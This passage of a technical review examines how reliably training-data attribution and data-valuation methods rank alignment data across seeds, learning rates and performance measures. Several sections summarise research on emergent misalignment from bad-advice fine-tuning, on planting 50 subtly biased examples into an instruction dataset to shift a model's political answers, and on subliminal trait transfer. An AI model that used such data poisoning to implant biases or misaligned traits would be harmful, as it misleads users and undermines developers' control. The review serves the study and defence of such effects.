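Real training stops short of the optimum, so the sum is approximate and developers have to check it on their own models. The sum also describes training in sequence, which can differ from training once on the pooled data. For example, under the formula, two copies of the same dataset shift the model twice as far as one. But a single run on the pooled copies, with the base model as its reference, has the same optimum as a run on one copy.

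The saving also removes averaging's protection against noise. When a team trains 64 separate models, their errors are independent and largely cancel in the average, but here all 64 scores come from the same six trained models. If the run on dataset C had an unlucky seed, the error enters all 32 mixtures that include C, and averaging over them does not remove it. To measure the ranking's stability, the team has to retrain the six models with new seeds and recalculate every value. With four seeds that takes 24 runs, as many as the leave-one-out experiment on datasets A to F.

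## Influence scores for alignment data when training is random

Retraining a model once for each of six datasets is practical, but retraining it for each of the thousands of examples in them is not. Gradient-based attribution instead scores every example using one trained model. Another training seed would have produced a different model and a different score for the same example, so a ranking based on one run partly reflects the randomness of that run.

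### Three estimates that need no retraining

*Influence functions* estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly less. Training looks for the weights at which the average loss, the model's error on its training data, is lowest. At that point the gradients of all the examples balance. Taking some weight off example k upsets the balance, so the lowest point moves. It moves furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and a matrix of curvatures called the Hessian, H, accounts for this. If m measures the model's behaviour, such as its loss on a test question, removing example k from N examples changes m by about

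(1/N) × ∇m · H⁻¹∇ℓₖ,

where ∇m and ∇ℓₖ are the gradients of m and of the loss on example k. The standard derivation, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) set out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training finds it. A neural network has many low points, and the initial weights and the data order both affect which one a run reaches. Influence functions ignore both kinds of randomness.

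*Gradient tracing*, best known from TracIn, adds up an example's effects on the loss during training. When a training step of size η uses example k, the loss on a test example falls by about η times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. TracIn averages these dot products over several checkpoints and needs no Hessian. But it follows only one run, so it doesn't account for other possible initial weights and data orders. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this problem in *F-INE* with a small network that learns handwritten digits. They changed only the order of the first two images of one digit. The first image had a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when the network saw it later.

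*TRAK* treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are the examples' gradients. It compresses each gradient with a random projection, then applies a leave-one-out formula from regression. It also averages over several separately trained models, which partly accounts for the random seed, but it gives the developer no standard error to show how much those models differ. Each extra model takes more compute, and an average over a few models is still noisy. When Panda and colleagues reshuffled the training data, the examples that TRAK selected as most influential changed considerably, as did those selected by influence functions and TracIn.

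### Treating a score as a distribution

One response is to train several models and look at the spread of each score. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) did this with training sets small enough to retrain the model without each image in turn. One set had 150 images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. For each training image, the study compared 50 models trained with it to 50 trained without it, with each group of 50 made up of the last five checkpoints from ten runs. It tested whether the image's average effect on each test image differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values for a small network.

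| Images and what varied | Retraining | Influence functions | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits, data order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Photographs, initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| Photographs, data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Retraining has no approximation error, so the high p-values in its column mean that the true effect of one image is usually too small to distinguish from noise. This fits the *Data Banzhaf* experiments, where leave-one-out rankings from different seeds were unrelated. Initial weights added more noise than data order. Larger networks had higher p-values. For a vision transformer, the average on the digits was 0.786 even with the initial weights fixed.

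The p-values are only a rough guide. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests the test is badly calibrated. Comparisons between rows are more trustworthy than the individual figures.

Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths, gave much steadier scores than retraining. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, because the effect being estimated varies from run to run. In their main comparison, no gradient method's average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining. The spread of the scores did correlate with the spread of the retraining effects for every method except cosine similarity. Gradient scores were therefore a poor guide to which images mattered, though their spread helped identify effects that were too noisy to measure. Nguyen and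 colleagues recommend relying on a score only when its spread is small. Such scores were rare, but most of their experiments produced some.

### Attributing the whole distribution of outcomes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the spread across training runs is part of the data's effect, so attribution should explain it too. They compare the distribution of a measured behaviour over training runs with the distribution that would result without a given example. The example's *distributional influence* is the difference between the two. A developer can define that difference as the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

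These definitions can rank examples differently. In a small regression problem, removing example 30 changed the average prediction most. Removing example 31 changed the average only modestly but made the predictions far more variable, and example 31 was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found digit images that strongly affected the variance but had very little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

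Mlodozeniec and colleagues use *unrolled differentiation* to predict the distribution without retraining for every example. This method follows the effect of down-weighting an example through every later training step, whereas TracIn adds up the immediate effects and ignores how later steps change them. Each run provides only one sample from the distribution, but the method can be applied to several runs to predict the final model each would have produced without the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions, unrolled differentiation approaches influence functions as training gets longer, even if the loss has many minima. This helps explain why influence functions work at all in neural networks.

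A change in spread can matter a great deal for safety. Suppose a model gives about 5% harmful answers in every training run. Without a certain dataset, nine runs in ten give 3% and the tenth gives 23%. The average is still 5%, so the dataset's mean influence is zero, but a team that trains and releases only one model would take a serious risk by dropping the dataset.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

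Panda and colleagues start from a similar problem, in which a developer suspects that two training examples are harmful. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points every time. Removing the second raises it by 1 point with a probability of 10% and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is 0.1 points in both cases, but the choice between them can depend on how many models the developer will train. A developer who will retrain once can be sure of a gain only by removing the first. One who will train ten models and keep the best should remove the second, because the chance of at least one 1-point gain is 65%.

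Panda and colleagues conclude that no single order of influence exists in general, because the right order depends on what the developer wants. They define an example's influence by how easily a test could detect whether training included it. The test can wrongly report that the example was missing (a false alarm) or fail to detect that it was missing (a miss). The *trade-off curve* gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. One example is more influential than another if its curve is lower everywhere, but two curves can cross, and then this rule doesn't rank the two examples.

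The curves in the two-point example cross only if training has other noise as well. Suppose this noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect the first removal 3.4% of the time and the second 10.9% of the time. At a 20% false-alarm rate, the order reverses, and the test would detect the first 37% of the time and the second 28%. Without this noise, the first removal would always be detectable and would count as more influential at every false-alarm rate.

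A single order returns, according to Panda and colleagues, when training is long. Their argument borrows from the theory of differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person's data from a published result. Training consists of many small updates, each giving a little evidence about whether the example was present. By a version of the central limit theorem, the combined evidence behaves like a single measurement from one of two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation, 1, and means that are μ apart. If α is the false-alarm rate, β the miss rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

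μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

at every point on the curve. Curves with different positive values of μ never cross, so sorting by μ gives one order. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test would detect a removal 26% of the time if μ is 1 and 91% of the time if μ is 3.

This argument assumes that training consists of many nearly identical steps, none of which dominates. The composition theorem behind it gives only an upper bound. For example, if each of 10,000 steps has a μ of 0.01, the whole run has a μ of at most 1. Ranking two training examples by their bounds could therefore reverse the order of their actual effects. A Gaussian limit also excludes the kind of effect that motivated the argument, a large change in one run out of ten. The Greek fine-tuning study, where one run in three scored much lower than the others, suggests that such outcomes occur.

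Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from one run with an algorithm called f-INE. At each checkpoint, f-INE compares the gradient of the test example with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the training example and one that doesn't. It also subtracts the signal from an auxiliary model to make successive measurements less dependent on each other. It then tries every threshold for telling the two sets of measurements apart and keeps the largest μ. f-INE therefore uses the variation between steps of one run, which may not resemble the variation between seeds.

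They tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They added 50 examples with a subtle bias against Joe Biden to LIMA, a public instruction dataset, and in a separate test added 50 about abortion. Negative answers increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, measured on only ten questions each. In the Biden test, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased examples. The top 20% under LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, contained 44%, and a random ranking would have 20%. These figures are averages over three training runs.

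The scores also varied less between the three runs. For each example, Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its scores by the absolute value of their mean, and the average of this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. This is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it seems, because the ratio becomes very large when a mean is close to zero, which is less likely with f-INE because it keeps the largest μ it finds. Their experiment on digits compared the selected examples directly, and f-INE selected more consistent sets than the other methods. But it was only 0.05% better than TracIn at finding wrongly labelled digits.

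### Which examples of bad advice do the most harm

The best evidence on alignment data comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad data in one narrow area learns to behave badly in many others. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers, ten times each. A second language model rated the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and they counted any answer rated below 3 as misaligned. Fine-tuning raised the misaligned share from under 5% to about 45%.

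They used the same questions to estimate each training example's influence, then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. Removing a random fifth changed almost nothing. Removing the most influential fifth reduced the misaligned share to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Changing only the seed can produce differences of 5 to 10 points in safety tests, so they needed the 12 seeds per filter.

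Removing examples from the two ends doesn't test the order of those in between, so Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten equal bins by influence and trained separate models on each bin. Compared with models trained on a random tenth of the examples, those trained on the least influential bin had a misaligned share about 20 points lower, and those trained on the most influential bin had one about 20 points higher. The share tended to rise with influence across the whole range, though not at every step between bins. These results support a coarse ranking of examples but not a fine one.

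An example's influence also differs from how harmful it looks. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, ranked a random bad example above a random good one more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 92% for influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour slightly more than filtering by WildGuard, because some bad examples did more damage than others.

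Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments in *Concept Influence* with four datasets, each half harmless and half bad (opinions, medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes). They compared ordinary influence functions with a version that replaces the test answer in the formula with a direction in the model's internal activity associated with a trait such as "evil". Removing the examples that either method ranked highest reduced the trait. For insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small, highly ranked part gave a score about ten times as high. But the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets. Two rankings can therefore both be useful at the extremes and still order many of the examples differently.

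A high score doesn't guarantee that training on the data will have the predicted effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated features that cause misaligned answers when amplified inside a model. The top documents described villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on them didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. This result shows why rankings need to be checked by retraining, though it doesn't directly test influence functions, because the scores came from activations rather than gradients and the study used a single seed.

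### Preference pairs from the middle of the ranking

With preference data, the examples with the highest influence may not be the best ones to keep. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization to train two small models on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. This method increases the model's *margin*, a measure of how strongly it has come to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. They scored every pair by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient on 3,000 validation pairs. They then continued training on the lowest, middle or highest third of scores and tested the resulting models on 300 further pairs.

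The lowest third made the models worse, and the average margin on the test pairs fell below zero. The middle third improved both the margin and the loss throughout. With the highest third, the margin kept rising, but the loss fell at first and then rose.

The average margin and the average loss can rise together, even though a larger margin means a smaller loss for any single pair. The loss for one pair is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is already close to zero when the margin is large, so increasing a large margin further barely reduces the loss. Suppose ten pairs each have a margin of 1, so the average loss is 0.31. If one margin rises to 20 and the other nine fall to 0, the average margin doubles to 2 and the average loss doubles to 0.62. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring pairs made the models overfit to a narrow set of preferences. They suggest that the validation pairs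 are an imperfect guide to what people prefer, because they contain disagreements and mistakes by annotators.

They then built a selection rule for larger models. Influence takes too long to calculate, so the rule uses two scores that correlate with influence and are faster to calculate. It keeps the pairs in the middle range of both. The next table shows how often a grader preferred Llama-3.1-8B's responses after preference training to its responses before training.

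| Pairs used for training | UltraFeedback test | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% | 75.9% |
| Best 64% according to a reward model | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Middle-ranked 64% | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| The 36% that the rule dropped | 64.3% | 61.2% |

The large gap between the selected and dropped pairs is good evidence that the rule separates useful data from less useful data. Its lead over the reward model is less certain, because the lead is only 1.3 points on one of the tests and the results don't include the spread over seeds. The main lesson for rankings is that pairs with high influence on a validation set may not be the most useful for training. More runs would make the influence scores more precise, but a team that kept the highest-scoring pairs would still be keeping the wrong ones.

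### Why some rankings agree across seeds

Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from different seeds of the same model. At a correlation of 0.8, the scores from two seeds put about four out of five pairs of examples in the same order. Averaging the scores from three seeds would raise the reliability from about 0.8 to 0.92.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) also found a stable ranking. They scored the pretraining data of small language models for its effect on induction heads, components that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. The top-ranked samples overlapped strongly across seeds. Removing the top-ranked samples, up to 10% of the data, delayed the formation of induction heads, while removing random samples had a negligible effect.

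By contrast, *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports unstable results from online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. The study tested whether the direction or the size of an answer's gradient could identify the answers that led to a learned behaviour. Across three seeds with otherwise identical settings, only gradient size worked for one seed, only direction for another, and both for the third. For one of the trained models, the result for gradient direction reversed when a fresh sample of its answers was used.

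Several differences could explain why some of these rankings are stable. Paulo and colleagues measured the influence of each example on a strong behaviour, averaged over 440 answers, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of one image on another. The runs on bad advice also started from the same pretrained model and trained only a small set of added weights. In online reinforcement learning, each run generates its own training data, so two seeds don't learn from the same examples. Stability also depends on how influence is distributed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the top 10% of samples supplied up to half of the total influence, and examples that far ahead of the rest can keep their ranks despite a lot of noise.

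These explanations are plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from comparing different studies. The exception is the starting point, since Nguyen and colleagues showed that fixing the initial weights reduces the noise, although their vision transformer results show that this is not always enough.

Changing the test prompts can change a ranking even when the training run stays the same. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fitted weights to 75 features of a model's behaviour, using different samples of 2,000 prompts. It reports that the weights were similar overall, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but that pairs of samples shared between two and four of their top five features.

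### From examples to sources

To rank datasets, a developer has to combine the scores of their examples. The usual way is to add them up. Leaving out the constant 1/N, the score of a source is

Σ ∇m · H⁻¹∇ℓₖ = ∇m · H⁻¹(Σ ∇ℓₖ),

summed over the examples in the source. Like a leave-one-out value, the sum depends on the source's size. Dividing by the number of examples gives an average effect per example, which is more useful for deciding where to collect more data.

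Errors specific to single examples cancel when thousands of scores are summed, but errors in ∇m and H do not, because every score from one run uses the same ∇m and H. If the seed changes ∇m by δ, the source's score changes by δ · H⁻¹(Σ ∇ℓₖ). Adding more examples of the same kind makes this error grow in proportion to the score, so the relative error stays the same.

Even a weak correlation between errors limits what averaging can do. If the errors of n examples each have a variance of σ² and every two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

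σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When ρ = 0.01, an average over 10,000 examples is only as precise as an average of 99 independent scores, and adding more examples cannot raise that number above 100.

The effect of the error from δ depends on each source's gradients, so it need not cancel between sources as the error from the shared baseline does in the leave-one-out experiment. An error in ∇m that raises the score of a dataset of refusals may lower the score of a dataset on manipulation. To measure this error, the developer has to repeat the training run, add up each source's scores within each run, and see how the totals vary between runs. Each run scores every source, so four runs give four totals for each of the six datasets, compared with 24 runs for the leave-one-out experiment. Repeating the run can't reveal errors common to all the runs, such as those from the base model, the grader or the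 influence formula.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pooling influence scores in *From Behavior to Provenance*. They trained small models to make predictions from tables of data, using 5,000 artificial tasks, each with a record of the mechanisms that generated it. The average rank correlation between repeats was 0.85 for single-task scores and 0.91 for scores pooled by mechanism. (Their introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86.) The modest gain is consistent with many of the errors being shared, but doesn't prove it, because pooling also shrinks the real differences.

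Their results also give two reasons not to trust a pooled ranking just because it is stable. First, TRAK's pooled scores had a correlation of 0.84 between repeats, yet removing the top-ranked 10% of tasks hurt the models barely more than removing random tasks. Second, the effects of removing tasks were not additive. Under influence functions, removing the top 5% of tasks lowered a measure of accuracy by 0.013 and removing the top 10% lowered it by 0.012, although summing the mostly positive scores would have predicted a larger loss for the larger removal.

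The top and bottom of a ranking can be stable across seeds even when the middle is not. Suppose the scores from two seeds are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, as in the bad-advice experiments. The table shows how many examples from each part of the first ranking would be in the same part of the second.

| Part of the ranking | Stay in the same part | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 56% | 10% |
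| Tenth just above the middle | 17% | 10% |
| Top third | 72% | 33% |
| Middle third | 50% | 33% |

Many examples in the middle of the ranking have nearly the same score, so a small error moves an example past hundreds of others. This is a problem for Zhang and colleagues' rule for selecting preference data, because it keeps the middle of the ranking, which is the hardest part to reproduce.

A source in the middle of a ranking can have a total near zero either because its examples have almost no effect or because strong positive and negative effects cancel. If a dataset's helpful examples add up to 500 and its harmful ones to −480, the total is 20. A 5% error in the positive part alone changes the total by 25, enough to reverse its sign. Splitting such a dataset and retraining on each part would tell us more about its value than recalculating the total.

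## Ranking changes that more runs cannot remove

Averaging over more training runs reduces errors that vary from run to run, but not the effects of choices that every run shares, such as the learning rate, performance measure, test prompts and data preparation. If another reasonable choice would reverse the order of two sources, experiments using the two choices measure different things, and more seeds only make each measurement more precise.

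### A repeatable ranking can still be wrong

In this invented example, a team compares three safety datasets, J, K and L, by training the same model separately on each. It uses one learning rate (the size of each training step) for all three, does 16 training runs per dataset, and later repeats the whole experiment. Utility is again the percentage of answers that are not harmful, and its standard deviation between runs is 2.0 points.

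| Dataset | First experiment | Second experiment | Rank both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 84.2 | 83.9 | 1 |
| K | 82.0 | 82.1 | 2 |
| L | 79.1 | 79.3 | 3 |

Either experiment resolves all three pairs, so every rank interval contains a single rank. But whoever trains the final model will tune the learning rate to the chosen dataset. The next table gives the noise-free averages at three learning rates.

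| Dataset | Half the shared rate | Shared rate | Twice the shared rate | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 83 | 84 | 80 | 84 |
| K | 81 | 82 | 86 | 86 |
| L | 80 | 79 | 75 | 80 |

After tuning, K is the best dataset. Choosing J has a *regret* of 2 points, meaning it is 2 points worse than the best available choice.

More runs make it more likely that J will be wrongly ranked above K, the better dataset. With one run per dataset at the shared rate, J beats K in about 76% of experiments, and K wins by chance in the other 24%. With 16 runs per dataset, J wins 99.8% of the time.

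The measured gap between two sources has three parts:

measured gap = D + B + noise.

D is the gap between two sources under the settings that matter for the decision, and B is the shift in that gap that arises because the experiment used different settings. For J minus K, D is −2 and B is +4, so the measured gap averages +2 and the order is reversed. More runs reduce the noise but do not change B. A ranking is repeatable if the noise is small, and valid for a decision if B is too small to change the order. Reliability measures only repeatability, because B is the same in every run and the calculation counts it as a real difference between the sources.

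### Learning rates and small proxy models

Large developers routinely run this risk, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A data team typically trains small "proxy" models on every candidate recipe with identical settings, for the sake of a fair comparison. A second team then tunes the large model's settings to the winning recipe.

In one experiment, GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters were trained on DCLM, a public web corpus, and on a version with stricter removal of repetitive documents, using two similar learning rates and three seeds. DCLM gave better results at the lower rate and the stricter version did at the higher one, both on validation loss (the error in predicting held-out text) and on the average of five benchmarks. A second experiment compared six mixtures of web text that a filter had rated as higher or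 lower quality. At a high learning rate, the mixture with 70% higher-rated text looked best. When each mixture was trained at its own best rate, an even split had a validation loss more than 0.05 lower than that mixture's. The best and worst mixtures differed by more than 0.2.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a different target. If L(i, λ) is the validation loss after training on recipe i with settings λ, the best recipe is the one with the lowest value of

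min over λ of L(i, λ).

This is the right target for a developer who will tune the final model. A team that adds safety data to a fixed post-training procedure should compare datasets under that procedure instead.

Measuring the tuned target directly takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues tuned their large models over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight decay values, or 72 combinations per recipe. Taking the best of many noisy results also favors recipes with more attempts, so they gave every recipe the same tuning budget.

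Their remedy for proxy models is to train with a very small learning rate, about 10 to 100 times below the usual one. A calculation for a single training step shows why this might work. Let a be the dot product of the training and validation gradients, which measures how well the two point the same way, and let b be the curvature of the validation loss along the training gradient. A step of size η then reduces the validation loss by about

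ηa − η²b/2.

If one dataset has both the higher a and the higher b, the two swap ranks at a step size of η = 2(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂). For example, if the first has a = 1.0 and b = 20 and the second has a = 0.9 and b = 10, they swap at η = 0.02. A step of 0.01 reduces the loss by 0.0090 on the first dataset and 0.0085 on the second, so the first ranks higher, but a step of 0.03 reduces it by 0.0210 and 0.0225, so the second does. Below the step size where they swap, only the alignment between training and validation data determines their order.

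This explains why the order becomes stable at small learning rates, but not why it should match the order after tuning. Wang and colleagues address this second question with a theorem about random-feature models, which pass the input through a fixed random layer and train only the weights on top. If the model is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, two datasets will, with high probability, rank in the same order as in an infinitely wide model. The infinite model reaches the best loss that this class of functions can achieve, so it stands in for a large, well-tuned model. In the proof, the loss separates into a steady drift, which reflects the quality of the data, and a random part from the individual updates, and the drift dominates when the learning rate is small.

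The theorem supports the remedy for language models only by analogy, so the case for it rests mainly on experiments. The theorem is about a model whose random features stay fixed, whereas a language model learns its features. In the proof, the model also trains until it is close to its best possible loss, but a proxy trained at a tiny learning rate for the usual number of steps stops far short of that.

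Wang and colleagues tested lower learning rates for small proxy models on 23 data recipes: ten mixtures of domains from the Pile corpus, three established web corpora, six quality-filter mixtures and four versions of DCLM with stricter removal of repetition. They completed more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the proxies' rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with those of a tuned GPT2-Large (774 million parameters). At rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxy models, and it exceeded 0.95 between the small GPT-2 model and a tuned billion-parameter Pythia model. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.92 means about 88%, which still leaves about 31 of the 253 pairs in the wrong order.

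A tiny learning rate also reduced the variation between seeds, and the ranking emerged early. With a 70-million-parameter proxy, the correlation was above 0.95 after about 27% of the training steps. Batch size and weight decay mattered much less than the learning rate.

These results cover models only up to a billion parameters. The DataDecide models of Magnusson and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues criticise for using one fixed configuration, stop at the same size. The results also cover only pretraining in which the model sees each text once. Fine-tuning on a small safety dataset usually repeats the data, and overfitting could change the ranking. At a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly measures how closely the training data resemble the validation data, so a poorly chosen validation set would give a very stable ranking based on similarity to the wrong data.

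There is less evidence from fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied how a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs, using added weights of different sizes. At one shared learning rate, the trait transferred best at a middle size. When the rate was tuned for each size, the trait transferred best with the smallest sets of weights, and transfer weakened steadily as size increased. The study compared model settings, not datasets, but ranking datasets at one shared learning rate is the same mistake.

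Borrowing settings from a smaller model to reduce tuning is risky. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that the best settings for preference training did not transfer reliably between model sizes. Even when the rankings agreed, the chosen setting could perform much worse than the best one. A partial run on the target model was often a better guide, though less so for large models. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation with the final ranking of 0.85 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for a 14-billion-parameter model. For fine-tuning data, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between rankings of selected subsets on 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, in a single check.

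### Changing the performance measure

A team that has settled its training procedure still has to choose a score. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* shows geometrically how much that choice can matter. Because semivalues are linear, a source's values under two scores determine its value under any weighted sum of them. Each source can therefore be plotted as a point with those two values as coordinates. The weights set a direction in the plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. Two sources swap places when the direction turns past the perpendicular to the line joining them.

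The study's robustness measure, Rₚ, is the average angle the direction must turn before p pairs have swapped, divided by 45 degrees, the largest possible average. Rₚ equals 1 when all the points lie on one straight line and is close to 0 when a slight change in the weights reorders many pairs. Calculating it requires no further training once the values are known.

The experiments used eight small classification datasets, with 100 training examples from each. The table gives the Kendall correlation between rankings of the same examples under different scores. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. Log loss penalises confident wrong predictions.

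| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log loss, Shapley | Accuracy and log loss, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
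| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

On the Credit data, a Shapley ranking based on accuracy tends to reverse the one based on F1. Sampling noise does not explain this, because the study used the same random orders for both scores, and the correlation between the two rankings barely changed across five repeats (standard error 0.01).

Banzhaf rankings are much more stable than Shapley rankings between accuracy and F1, except on Pol. Banzhaf gives most weight to medium-sized subsets, and on the Titanic data those are the sizes where accuracy and F1 agree best about which examples help. On the Breast data the two scores agree about equally well at every size, so Shapley rankings are almost as stable as Banzhaf rankings. The advantage does not extend to log loss, where Banzhaf rankings agree better than Shapley rankings on three datasets, worse on four and about equally on Heart. Log loss is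 also outside the family of scores that the geometric measure covers in this comparison, so a high Rₚ does not show that a ranking will stay stable when the score changes to log loss.

Diehl and Wilson varied three choices that a developer might make without much thought: how to score models trained on very small subsets, whether to take the square root of an error, and how heavily to penalise false positives. Under a rule that drops the lowest-ranked tenth of examples, these changes moved 2% to 5% of all examples into or out of the dropped group, equal to a fifth to a half of the group's size. Banzhaf was far steadier than Shapley under the first change, but no steadier under the other two.

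Taking the square root of the error can change a Banzhaf ranking, even though it never changes which of two models is better. Suppose a model trained on source i has a mean squared error of 16, or 9 if a third source is present, while source j gives 25 and 1. By squared error, i is ahead by 9 in the first comparison and behind by 8 in the second, so Banzhaf ranks i above j. After taking square roots, i is ahead by 1 and behind by 2, so j ranks first. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, because its ranking depends only on the order of the scores of the models trained without each source, and an increasing transformation preserves that order.

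Diehl and Wilson also show that an evaluator with a stake in the result can exploit this freedom by rescoring already trained models under every defensible measure and publishing the most favourable one. This takes little extra computation. On a credit dataset, changing the treatment of small subsets moved the median example's Shapley payment by about five times the average payment. A data team with no payments to make can still fool itself if it picks the measure after seeing which dataset comes last. Choosing the measure before the experiment prevents this, but the measure may still be the wrong one.

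Even an exact ranking under the right measure may not identify the best data to keep. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) points out that different utility functions can have identical Shapley values, so the values alone cannot determine which subset trains the best model. It identifies validation accuracy as a poor utility for data selection because accuracy averages over classes and groups that benefit from different training examples.

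### Validation data and preprocessing

Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that random errors in validation data push the values of training examples in one direction, rather than raising some and lowering others. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new point according to the closest training examples, and added random noise to the features of the validation points. The Shapley values of the training examples moved towards zero, and fewer were positive.

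The noise has this effect because it changes which training examples are a validation point's nearest neighbours. Near the boundary between two classes, the neighbours carry mixed labels, so positive and negative contributions cancel and the values bunch together. Further from the boundary, the noise mainly reduces the number of examples with a positive value. Adding validation points with the same noise would only make the estimates of the shrunken values more precise.

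This is good evidence that the values change but weaker evidence that their order does. If all the values shrank by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. The study reports the spread of the values and the number of positive ones, which don't show how many pairs changed places. A rule that drops everything with a negative value would drop more data as the validation set got noisier. The study's proposed correction restores the spread and the share of positive values, but it takes both from a clean validation set, and a team with a clean set would not need the correction.

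Rankings also depend on how the training data is prepared. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) deleted between 1% and 30% of the entries in nine data tables and handled the gaps with 12 standard methods, such as inserting the column's average or predicting the missing entry. The rankings of the remaining data changed under all four valuation methods they tried, including Banzhaf. In one example, the ranking after deleting incomplete columns and the ranking after predicting the missing entries had a Kendall correlation of only 0.32.

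That figure probably overstates the effect of preprocessing. The Shapley values are estimated from random orders, so two repeats with the same preprocessing would not agree perfectly either. The significance test that Naggita and LaChance report compares the correlation with 0, which shows that the two rankings are related but does not separate the effect of the filling method from estimation noise. Comparing the correlation between each pair of methods with the correlation between two repeats of one method would separate them.

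Their experiments also show that ranking data by average accuracy can undervalue rare cases. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% of the runs succeeded, and two Shapley methods gave the failed runs lower values. Dropping low-valued data therefore removed failures disproportionately. In most of the nine datasets, removing the lowest-valued 20% made the classes less balanced. A safety team could make the same mistake if its test had 950 ordinary harmful requests and 50 about biological weapons, because a training dataset that helped only with those 50 would look almost worthless.

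### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The choice of measure for alignment data depends partly on values. A model should help with legitimate requests and refuse dangerous ones, and a dataset that improves one behavior can damage the other. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) mixed a safety dataset with each of three general instruction datasets. In all three cases, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in general capability. Ranking such mixtures by safety would therefore tend to give the reverse of their order by capability.

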